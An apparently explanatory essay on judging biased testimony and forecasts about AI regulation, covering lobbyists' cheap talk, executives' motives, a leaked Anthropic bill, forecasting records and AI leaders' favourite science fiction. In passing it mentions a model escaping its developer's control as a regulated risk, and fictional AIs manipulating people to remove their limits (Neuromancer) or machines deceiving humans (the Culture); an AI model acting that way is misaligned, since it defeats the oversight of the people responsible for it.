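She would learn more if he stayed silent. He says nothing about 2 of the harmful bills and 16 of the harmless ones, so if he said nothing about this bill, she would lower her estimate of the chance that it is harmful from 20% to 11%.

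An honest speaker who doesn't know the subject can be as uninformative as a biased one. A professor of computer science who has never studied why companies move might warn about half of the harmful bills and half of the harmless ones. A poor record is a sign that a speaker's forecasts are unreliable, even if the legislator can't tell whether the cause is bias or ignorance.

She should give much more weight to a campaigner who wants the bill to pass and still admits it will drive companies away. Lawyers call this a statement against interest. If campaigners admit it about 6 of the 20 harmful bills and 4 of the 80 harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is 6.

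| Speaker | Warns about harmful bills | Warns about harmless bills | Chance of harm after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyist against the bill | 18 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 22% |
| Honest but uninformed professor | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 20% |
| Campaigner for the bill | 6 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 60% |

This is a reason to take seriously Bengio's concession that SB 1047 would be a real burden for very advanced open models, and Brooks's concession that the bill didn't expressly prohibit them. But people sometimes concede a small point to seem fair before making a large claim, so it matters whether the concession hurts their case.

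A lobbyist's warning is evidence that a bill is harmless only if he is more likely to warn about a harmless bill than a harmful one. Some listeners go too far and treat it that way regardless. If the legislator ignores him completely, she should return to the 20% she started from, not to zero. She should also judge any evidence he brings separately, because she can check a signed lease on an office in Texas, for example, without trusting him.

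Ten lobbyists like him who formed their views independently would together raise her estimate to about 45%. If all ten relied on the same trade group's briefing, their warnings would raise it little more than a single warning would.

### Cheap talk

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of how much an expert who has a stake in the outcome can tell a listener. The expert in the model uses what economists now call cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make freely and the listener can't check.

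Suppose a law will cost an industry between nothing and $100 million, with every figure equally likely. Only the industry's lobbyist knows the true cost. The higher the cost the legislator expects, the more she will soften the law. The lobbyist wants her to act as though the cost were $10 million higher than it is. If she believed his figures, he would add $10 million to the true cost. She would learn to subtract $10 million, he would start adding $20 million, and soon she could no longer learn anything from his exact figures.

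The lobbyist can still tell her something if he keeps it vague. Suppose "low" means less than $30 million and "high" means more. She assumes the average for each, which is $15 million for "low" and $65 million for "high". If the true cost is $20 million, he wants her to act on $30 million. Her estimate will be $15 million below what he wants if he says "low" and $35 million above it if he says "high", so he does best by truthfully saying "low". The dividing line has to be $30 million because a lobbyist whose true cost is $30 million wants her to act on $40 million, which is equally far from $15 million and $65 million.

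With a gap of $10 million between what the two of them want, two categories are the most he can credibly use. If costs run from 0 to 1 and the gap is *b*, he can use *k* categories only if

2*k*(*k* − 1)*b* < 1

With a gap of $2 million (*b* = 0.02), the predictor could use five distinct messages about the cost. The legislator can't learn anything from him if the gap is $25 million or more. If someone with a large stake tells her that a law will cost "$83.4 million", she should take it to mean only "a lot".

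Lobbyists usually have some reason not to exaggerate, because they have to face the same legislators next year and some of their claims can be checked later. Actions are also more convincing than words. Threatening to leave California costs a company nothing, so the threat is more credible if the company has already bought land in Nevada.

### When companies want regulation

The lobbyist's interest was easy to identify because his employers would lose if the bill passed. But a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a licensing rule costs a large AI laboratory $1 a month per subscriber and costs its small competitors $5. If the competitors raise their prices by $3 to cover part of that cost, the large laboratory can also raise its price by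 $3 and make an extra $2 per subscriber.

The same year, the economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The bootleggers' profits didn't make the Baptists insincere or show whether the laws were good.

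CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls that OpenAI advocated licences in 2023. OpenAI could have been acting out of self-interest, concern for the public, or both. Companies may also want rules because they fear each other's mistakes. Clark told Axios in 2024 that a bad accident or misuse would "set the industry back decades", and called government regulation "essential" for that reason. That motive is commercial, but most of the public would also like to avoid such an accident.

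Companies can support or oppose regulation out of self-interest, so legislators have to look at who would bear the cost of each clause. An expensive licence would keep out small competitors, but California's SB 53 could hardly do so, because its heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers. A wish to burden small competitors is therefore a poor explanation for Anthropic's endorsement of the law.

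### Are warnings of catastrophe a sales pitch?

Some critics think AI executives warn of human extinction because the warnings make their products sound powerful or distract governments. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette companies, which from 1953 answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead talk about future dangers, so that present harms such as discrimination seem small and only the companies seem able to control the technology.

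His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 several executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them followed it. A European Commission document from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, but in September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the executives' warning and praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed.

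The broken moratorium is weak evidence of insincerity, because a company that sincerely wanted everyone to stop would still lose by stopping alone. Musk is harder to excuse, since he announced his own new AI company that July. The European part of the story has a larger problem with timing. Kayser-Bril wrote that von der Leyen pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months after her speech, but the Commission did not propose postponing the high-risk duties until November 2025. In the meantime the EU had added duties for general-purpose models, with the strictest for the most powerful, so the executives faced more regulation even if they had been trying to avoid it.

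Some of the warnings also came before there was anything to sell. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A sceptic could object that such warnings later helped OpenAI attract donors and staff. That objection doesn't apply to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers.

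If fear sold AI, the largest companies would presumably use it too, but most of their leaders have played down the danger. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, has said he doesn't worry about the technology. Kayser-Bril pointed out that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He took the contrast with AI companies as a sign of their cunning, but it fits at least as well with their being sincere, because businesses rarely tell customers that their product might kill everyone.

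The marketing theory therefore explains the early warnings badly, though it does better with later changes in emphasis. By November 2023, when OpenAI had a popular product and governments were writing rules, Altman was saying he didn't think humanity would go extinct. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but his new view was also more convenient. What executives wrote before they had companies to protect is better evidence of their beliefs than what they say now.

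A legislator who knew exactly why AI executives warn about AI still wouldn't know how dangerous it is. A legislator who distrusts the executives can set their warnings aside and ask researchers who don't sell AI.

### The leaked bill

A company's draft law is better evidence of its motives than a speech, because the draft must specify who may do what. The federal bill that *Politico* published on 16 October 2026 is a useful test of what Anthropic wants.

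Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check the laboratories' models and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.

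Anthropic's draft is evidence against the theory that the company supports regulation in order to raise its rivals' costs. If Anthropic wanted to keep out competitors, it should have asked for expensive licences, but it didn't. Even the evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

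It fits better with a company trying to protect itself from the government. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Hashim reported that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

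But a company that sincerely feared catastrophe might also have asked for a court's protection after officials took its best models off the market in June. Hashim strongly criticised the draft, but thought its provisions on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research improved on the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. A company interested only in protecting itself had little reason to include those provisions.

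Suppose a company that mainly wanted to protect itself would write a draft like this 80% of the time, and one that mainly wanted safety would do so 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 2, so someone who began at 50% should think it 67% likely that self-protection was the main motive. These numbers are invented, but a moderate shift seems about right.

Anthropic's later statements add little. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things it wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft need not include everything a company wants, but thought this one showed that Anthropic would settle for too little. Cimino also called the clause overriding state laws "not precise enough" and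 promised to rewrite it. Either kind of company would probably have made that promise after such a public row.

Calvin predicted that the bill would make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. Lawyers can test this prediction by comparing the draft with existing law, without knowing why Anthropic wrote it.

### Who has forecast AI well

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and began to wonder what "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over about twenty years he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living.

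Tetlock published the results of his study of expert predictions in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain didn't happen. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. Tetlock later found that a small number of volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, predicted world events consistently well.

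Superforecasters have done much less well on AI. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the first 38 questions with known answers. But on four tests of AI's abilities, superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the results that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July.

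Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public expected progress to be much too slow, and AI experts were somewhat better. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and their error was small. Todd suggested that when a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to eighteen. By contrast, the median estimate in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

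The people with the largest financial interest in optimism had one of the best records. They had seen unreleased models, which the superforecasters hadn't, and this knowledge evidently improved their forecasts more than their bias worsened them.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled forecasts as correct, and its misses include predictions by Musk, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Five hand-picked forecasts are weak evidence, but the contrast with Todd shows that the scoring rule matters. A prediction that comes true nine months late does rather well under Todd's rule but is a complete miss under a yes-or-no rule.

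Progress was also fast during Todd's 18 months, so anyone who always predicted fast progress would have seemed a good forecaster. His questions about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics all depended on that trend, so they provide fewer independent tests than they seem to. The direction of forecasters' mistakes can also change. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

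The largest continuing source of expert forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. It surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which already looks dated, the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

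Experts on government may not deserve more of a legislator's trust than AI industry figures do. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts how AI and its governance would look in 2035, and they "disagreed on almost everything" (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). They did agree that nobody was ready to govern the technology. With that much disagreement, many of them must be wrong, as Tetlock noticed about Cold War analysts.

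### Does skill at forecasting AI carry over to laws?

Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may still be poor at predicting what a law will do. Benchmark scores often follow a smooth trend, but the effect of a law depends on how legislators, regulators, courts and companies react to one another.

Kokotajlo, who predicted that SB 1047 would not stifle progress, has one of the best reputations for forecasting AI. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, an imagined history of the next five years. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked its claims and concluded that the technical forecasts, such as chatbots developing into agents, had held up, while those about politics and culture mostly hadn't. Kokotajlo's forecast about SB 1047 was political and economic, so his technical record adds little weight to it. For the same reason, LeCun's technical record adds little weight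 to his forecast that start-ups would die.

A good record on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones about the same subject. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy so far and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so neither optimists nor pessimists can claim from the results that the better forecasters agree with them.

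AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and a legislator could ask one about a bill at little cost. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what will happen if a bill passes, than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander consulted thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

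Answers to conditional questions can also be misleading when something else, such as an accident, makes both a law and a fall in investment more likely. An AI forecaster could try to allow for this by making an estimate for every combination of possible causes. Ten yes-or-no causes have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for a machine. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knew of no study of how well it works.

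The institute is testing forecasters with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on from the same point, so they can see what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe for a real law. Success in the game wouldn't prove that a forecaster could predict the effects of AI laws, but failure would be a good reason to doubt it.

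Nobody appears to have published a scored record of forecasts about the effects of AI laws. Forecasting sites mostly ask whether a law will pass. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the U.S. federal government would enact legislation substantively regulating AI before 2026, and Metaculus has asked whether the government will require safety checks for AI models by January 2029. The closest thing to such a record is the comparison of forecast and actual costs of regulation in older industries, but regulators made most of those forecasts.

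*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that LEAP asked its panel two related questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026: how likely a major government was to restrict the release of an AI model, and how likely large economies were to slide into authoritarianism. Two days after the survey closed, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. Forecasters answered many of the survey's questions separately for different speeds of AI progress. The institute could likewise ask for separate answers with and without a particular law.

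Questions about regulation for a forecasting panel would need careful wording, so that panellists predict what a law will do rather than what experts will think of it. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its account of one question after its first report, because the question had asked panellists to predict the panel's own later judgement.

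The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, which leaves a few weeks to collect forecasts about them. A panel could predict whether any large developer will withhold a model from customers in those two states while selling it elsewhere in the country, and how much developers will pay for audits in Illinois in 2028. If executives, lawyers, economists and superforecasters answered the same questions, legislators would eventually learn which group's predictions to trust.

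## The science fiction that AI researchers read and cite

Members of a panel of AI experts could all make the same mistakes, known as correlated errors, if they took their ideas about powerful machines from the same few novels. Ten lobbyists who rely on one briefing have the same weakness. Novels could only have this effect if people in AI read the same books and those books agreed about power and government.

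### Twenty researchers in Britain

Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure. They presented the interviews as a pilot study in *What AI researchers read* and combined them with earlier evidence. They found that literature played a role in what researchers study, why they chose the career, how they form a community, how they explain their work, how they think about ethics, and how they imagine the societies their work could lead to.

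*Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022) describes one researcher who wanted to work on robot cognition because of Isaac Asimov's robot stories, whose heroine, Susan Calvin, is a robot psychologist. Another, who worked on networks, said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface but hadn't given them their research ideas. A major British AI centre has communal areas named after Asimov and the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them.

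Some of the reading had nothing to do with robots. A researcher who worked on computers and emotion said reading Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of people, and another said *Madame Bovary* helped in thinking about ethics. Many researchers knew films such as *The Terminator* partly because they had to explain to the public how real AI differs from the AI in those films.

Science fiction dominated when researchers imagined future societies, the area closest to forecasting what a law will do. They mentioned Banks's novels about a civilisation called the Culture and Kim Stanley Robinson's trilogy about settlers on Mars. But one person's model for a world without work was the Bloomsbury group, the circle of English writers and artists around Virginia Woolf.

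Twenty interviews can show that reading matters to some researchers, but they are too few to estimate how many. Even if the twenty were a random sample and ten said a novel had influenced them, the share among all British AI researchers could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. People who agree to discuss their reading may also be keener readers than their colleagues. The study was about researchers, but founders, investors and policy chiefs make most of the public forecasts about regulation. Dillon wrote that larger studies should test the six categories.

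She was also wary of neat stories about novels causing inventions. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story, as people often say. His fictional space elevator did inspire Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, to spend six months trying, unsuccessfully, to design a way of hauling things into space.

### Astronomers, and AI researchers in China

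*Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* (2018) reported that there were few studies of how computer scientists use science fiction, and no large survey of AI researchers seems to have appeared since. The closest is a survey of astronomers, *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations* (Stanway, 2022). A poster at Britain's national astronomy meeting invited people to place a sticker on a chart to show how much they liked science fiction and how much it had influenced them. Of the 239 who responded, 93% liked science fiction and 69% said it had influenced their career or life choices.

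These figures are probably too high for astronomers in general, because the poster was about science fiction and fans were more likely to stop and read it. Also, 404 of the 643 people at the conference left no sticker. The share influenced by science fiction would fall from 69% to 26% if it had influenced none of those 404, and rise to 88% if it had influenced all of them.

Stanway got a better response from her own department at Warwick, where 36 of about 45 people on a discussion forum answered. Of those 36, 29 were fans of science fiction or had been inspired by it. Even if everyone who didn't answer disliked the genre, those 29 would be nearly two-thirds of the forum's users. But several people said they had loved science before they came to science fiction, and some, especially older colleagues, said the Moon landings or television documentaries had mattered more. In an Australian survey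 of 575 people interested in both science and *Doctor Who*, at least three-quarters thought the programme had had no effect on their education or career.

It would be surprising if AI researchers liked science fiction much less than astronomers do. But none of these surveys asked people what they expected to happen. A novel can persuade a teenager to study computing without affecting her views on licensing thirty years later.

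Evidence from outside Britain and the United States is mostly anecdotal. In *Meet the authors*, Zhao, Lu and Zeng answered questions about how they had become AI researchers in China. Enmeng Lu said that films such as *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and *Bicentennial Man*, which he described as showing humans and robots living in harmony, had made him want to help bring about that future. Both films are American, and the second is based on an Asimov story, so researchers in China and the United States share some of this background. Lu's description of *A.I.* is odd, because the film includes a scene in which a crowd cheers as people destroy robots for entertainment. His colleague Yuxuan Zhao credited his own curiosity and a good team leader, and didn't mention fiction.

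For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Hungary who weren't studying science or technology. Only 15 said they liked science fiction, but many of the 60 mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when describing a bad future. An earlier study found that members of Hungary's AI Coalition also brought up science fiction when they discussed what might go wrong. So people outside AI research, probably including legislators, also know films such as *The Terminator*.

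### What AI leaders cite

Banks is the favourite author among the heads of AI and technology companies. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects their statements about him. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called the Culture novels "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future", where "post-AGI" means after machines can do everything people can. Elon Musk described himself in 2018 as a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". He named the barges his rockets land on after spaceships in Banks's novels. Mark Zuckerberg chose Banks's *The Player of Games* for his book club in 2015, and Jeff Bezos tried to have Amazon adapt the Culture series for television.

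Sam Altman's best-known reference to science fiction is to the 2013 film *Her*, about a man who falls in love with his operating system. He posted the single word "her" in May 2024, on the day OpenAI announced an assistant that could hold a spoken conversation. Commentators often link Altman to the Culture as well, but he did not make that comparison himself.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that people who discuss radical futures often do so in a "sci-fi" tone, with uploaded minds and space travel. This was one reason he had previously said little about AI's benefits. He thought the tone made outsiders take the claims less seriously and brought in "unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable". He was right about the first effect. In interviews conducted a few years ago for *Expert views about missing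 AI narratives*, almost all the academics said that superintelligence belonged more to fiction than to reality.

Amodei has found it hard to avoid referring to fiction in his essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* takes its title from a 1967 poem and ends with a discussion of *The Player of Games*. *The Adolescence of Technology* begins with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". Amodei wrote that his mind "keeps going back to that scene". *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his 2026 essay on regulation, compares slow governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

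Amodei's summary of *The Player of Games* leaves out part of how the Culture wins. The hero, a champion game player from the Culture, visits a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through a complicated game, and he beats the emperor. Amodei took the victory to show that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" even against ruthless competitors. But the machines that run the Culture sent the hero there to bring the empire down and hid the plan from him. During the final crisis, a disguised Culture drone deflects a shot meant for him, the emperor dies and the empire falls apart. The Culture therefore wins partly through deception and better weapons. Amodei added his own argument that people's ordinary feelings about fairness and cooperation accumulate over time until they produce democracy and the rule of law. That may be true, but the outcome of the game isn't evidence for it because Banks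 made it up.

Jack Clark, Amodei's colleague, cited a much darker book, Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash*, which is about an America whose government has almost disappeared. On 6 August 2022 Clark promised his Twitter followers one "spicy take" on AI policy for every like. In one of them he forecast that a few companies would rewire the world, and he called the result a "Libertarian Snowcrash wonderland". Elsewhere in the thread he wrote that many of the most reliable ways to reduce AI risk would require monitoring all the software on every computer, which is close to the surveillance that Thiel fears. So he could imagine governments doing far too little or far too much. Clark also writes science fiction himself, and ends most issues of his newsletter with a short story.

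These statements show that several leaders know the same books, but may make the books seem more influential than they are. Journalists quote an executive who names a spaceship after a novel, but nobody records which executives never mention novels. A chief executive may also praise a fictional utopia because it makes his product sound appealing.

### Five imagined worlds

If these novels influence forecasts about regulation, the influence should depend on what happens in them. The table describes the Culture novels, *Snow Crash*, *Neuromancer*, Asimov's robot stories, and Frank Herbert's *Dune*, which contains fiction's best-known ban on AI.

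| Work | Who holds power | What machines make possible | What goes wrong | What law does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's robot stories (from 1940) | A robot manufacturer, and later the machines that manage the world economy | Obedient workers, then an economy without war or unemployment | Robots obey their built-in rules in ways nobody expected | Governments ban most uses of robots on Earth |
| *Dune* (1965) | An emperor, noble families and a monopoly on space travel | Machines once did people's thinking for them | People who owned the machines enslaved the rest; much later, a hero's followers start a holy war | A religious ban on thinking machines has lasted ten thousand years |
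| *Neuromancer* (1984) | Corporations and one very rich family | A shared virtual world, and AIs that can plan in secret | An AI manipulates people into removing the limits on it | A special police force restricts how intelligent AIs can become, and fails |
| The Culture novels (1987–2012) | Superintelligent machines called Minds | Plenty for everyone, without work or money | Wars, and secret interference in other civilisations | The Culture has no laws at home, though a drone may follow a murderer to prevent another killing |
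| *Snow Crash* (1992) | Businesses, private police and the Mafia | A virtual world called the Metaverse | A media tycoon spreads a virus that controls people's minds | Almost nothing, because the federal government controls only scraps of land |

In all five works, a small group has most of the power and ordinary lawmaking hardly matters. Some of these worlds do have elections. Citizens of the Culture vote on whether to go to war, and Asimov's politician Stephen Byerley rises to lead a world government. But Byerley discovers that the machines managing the economy are quietly pushing their opponents out of important jobs, and Susan Calvin tells him this may be a good thing. Nobody in these works passes an AI law, finds that it works badly and replaces it, as Colorado's legislators did.

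The reason may be that amending a law makes a dull story. The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold told the magazine Nautilus that fiction "rewards maximizing drama, not sensible, prudent problem solving". A thriller would have little plot if an auditor found the fault and the company fixed it before launch. For the same reason, one gifted person often decides what happens, such as the hacker in *Snow Crash* or the young duke in *Dune*. Someone who knew about government only from these books might expect heroes to achieve more, and committees less, than they really do.

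The authors disagree about almost everything else. Asimov and Banks mostly trusted very intelligent machines to rule well, though Banks had doubts. He wrote that humans in the Culture have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and one of his characters joins the enemy because he can't bear a society ruled by machines. In *Dune*, the danger came from the machines' owners, who enslaved the people who let machines think for them. *Snow Crash* has no superintelligent machine, and its villain is a businessman.

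These works also differ on how bans turn out. Herbert's ban lasts for millennia, and people train themselves to do the calculations computers used to do. Musa Giuliano (2020) suggested in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* that the revolt behind the ban, the Butlerian Jihad, may be named after the Victorian writer Samuel Butler. In 1863 Butler called for the destruction of every machine, possibly as a joke. In *Neuromancer* the police arrest the hero for helping an AI escape its limits, and the AI kills them. After it breaks free, life on Earth goes on much as before. Asimov's robot company responds to the ban on Earth by selling robots for use in space, which resembles the investor Elad Gil's prediction that regulation would send AI overseas.

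A reader can therefore find support in these books for several incompatible forecasts. Readers who fear rule by companies can find it in *Snow Crash*, and those who think regulators will always be outwitted can find it in *Neuromancer*. None of the five books is about a country that regulates its companies and loses a technological race to a rival, so people in AI must have got the prediction about China from somewhere else, most likely from the Cold War and the news.

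### Stross's charge

The science fiction writer Charles Stross argued in Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction* that technology billionaires grew up on old American science fiction and are now trying to make it real. In a 2023 talk quoted by Willison (2023), he said they had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s, which are mostly about hackers and ruthless corporations, and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". He repeated an internet joke in which a novelist invents something called the Torment Nexus as a warning, and a company proudly announces that it has built one.

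In the same talk, *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (2023), Stross called himself and other science fiction authors "terrible guides to the future". He said that they write to entertain, and that they reuse one another's ideas because readers expect them to. If he is right, ten novels with the same kind of robot uprising don't amount to ten independent opinions that robots will rebel.

Stross's best example is Zuckerberg's virtual world. He wrote that Zuckerberg had spent $10 billion trying to create the Metaverse from *Snow Crash*. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* reports that Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, has named the novel as an influence. Zuckerberg's company bought Oculus in 2014. But the horrors of Stephenson's dystopian America come mostly from the collapse of government, not from the Metaverse, which many of his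 characters enjoy.

The economist Noah Smith made a similar objection in his Noahpinion blog post *In defense of science fiction*. He conceded that readers sometimes take a warning as an invitation. After Michael Lewis published *Liar's Poker*, about the greed of bond traders in the 1980s, fans wrote to ask him how they could become bond traders. But most of the projects on Stross's list, such as settling Mars and living longer, are usually presented as good in science fiction. Smith added that Stross had also complained that billionaires had absorbed the right-wing values of editors such as John W. Campbell all too faithfully, which would mean they hadn't misread anything. They may also have chosen books that matched opinions they already held.

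Banks's popularity is hard to explain in either of these ways. The Culture is a utopia, so people who want to build it haven't mistaken a dystopia for a plan. Banks was also a socialist who disliked the very rich, so billionaires who love his books can't simply be choosing authors who share their politics. Boucher and McAvan suggest that these readers miss his irony. The Culture has a secret service, Special Circumstances, that deceives and kills people for the sake of a better future. Boucher and McAvan think this appeals to technology leaders because it seems to excuse the harm that AI may do on the way to abundance.

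Their interpretation of the novels is persuasive, but they have little evidence about the people who read them. Musk's family office is called Excession, after a Banks novel about a mysterious object far more advanced than the Culture. They infer from the name that Musk sees himself as a superior intellect who manipulates others towards a goal only he can see. He may, but people also name companies after books just because they enjoyed them.

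Clark's tweet is direct evidence against Stross's charge, at least as a general rule, because Clark read *Snow Crash* as a dystopia and cited it as a future to avoid.

### Citing a book without relying on it

These references may simply be shorthand. When Vicsek and Pinter asked one student to describe a very bad future, she answered, "Like the Matrix!" and expected the interviewer to understand. About a third of the students did something similar. Most of those interviewed didn't think the films would come true, and British focus groups in an earlier study also used fiction more to illustrate points than as a source of facts.

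AI pioneers have long used stories to illustrate arguments. In a 1964 passage that Musa Giuliano quotes, Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control systems called cybernetics, described a tale in which a man wishes on a magic monkey's paw for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener argued that a machine that learns may likewise do what its owner asked for instead of what the owner wanted. An engineer can judge that argument without knowing the story.

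One way to tell whether a reference is shorthand or a reason is to delete it and see what remains of the argument. Clark's forecast still has support without the reference to Stephenson, because elsewhere in his thread he explained that AI is expensive, that companies have the money, and that governments were too far behind to know how to regulate it. These reasons can be checked, and they don't depend on Stephenson's fiction. Amodei's argument also holds up without Treebeard, because he supported the comparison with the speed at which AI had learned to write code. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that regulation and misplaced fears can reduce the benefits of a technology, and cited nuclear power and supersonic flight. Those are at least real cases, even if regulation explains less of them than he implied.

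Hassabis's remark about the Culture novels holds up less well. If he believes they are the best picture of life after AGI, he needs some reason to expect that superintelligent machines will be kind and that people will be content to let them rule. Banks never had to explain how anyone built the first trustworthy Mind. Hassabis may well have such reasons, but praise for the novels doesn't supply them.

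Deleting the reference can't reveal all of a story's influence, because the story may affect someone long before they write an argument. Grba (2025) worries in *Insidious Imaginaries* that science fiction makes certain ideas attractive whether or not they are sound, and crowds out alternatives. Clark had good reasons to expect companies to become very powerful. But if he had known a famous novel about a dull compromise between companies and regulators, he might have considered outcomes like that too.

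## Whether shared stories bias the field's expectations

A few novels may have limited the futures that Clark thinks of. It is a much larger claim that fiction has biased the forecasts of a whole field, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. People in AI share a body of fiction.
2. Stories change what people expect to happen.
3. The stories that people in AI share are misleading about power and regulation.
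4. The resulting errors are common to the group, so they don't cancel out when someone averages many people's forecasts.

The argument depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 24% chance.

The claim that people in the field read the same stories is the easiest to accept. Several heads of technology companies praise the same novels by Banks, and British researchers mentioned Banks and Asimov in interviews, although nobody has surveyed the whole field. Psychologists have tested, mostly on students, whether stories change what people believe.

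### Adding a cause to a forecast

Two events can't be more probable together than either is alone. In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported that professional forecasters, as a group, broke this rule. They had questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

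The forecasters also thought a 30% fall in American oil consumption was less likely (0.22%) than the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36%). Similarly, Canadian students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, but a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

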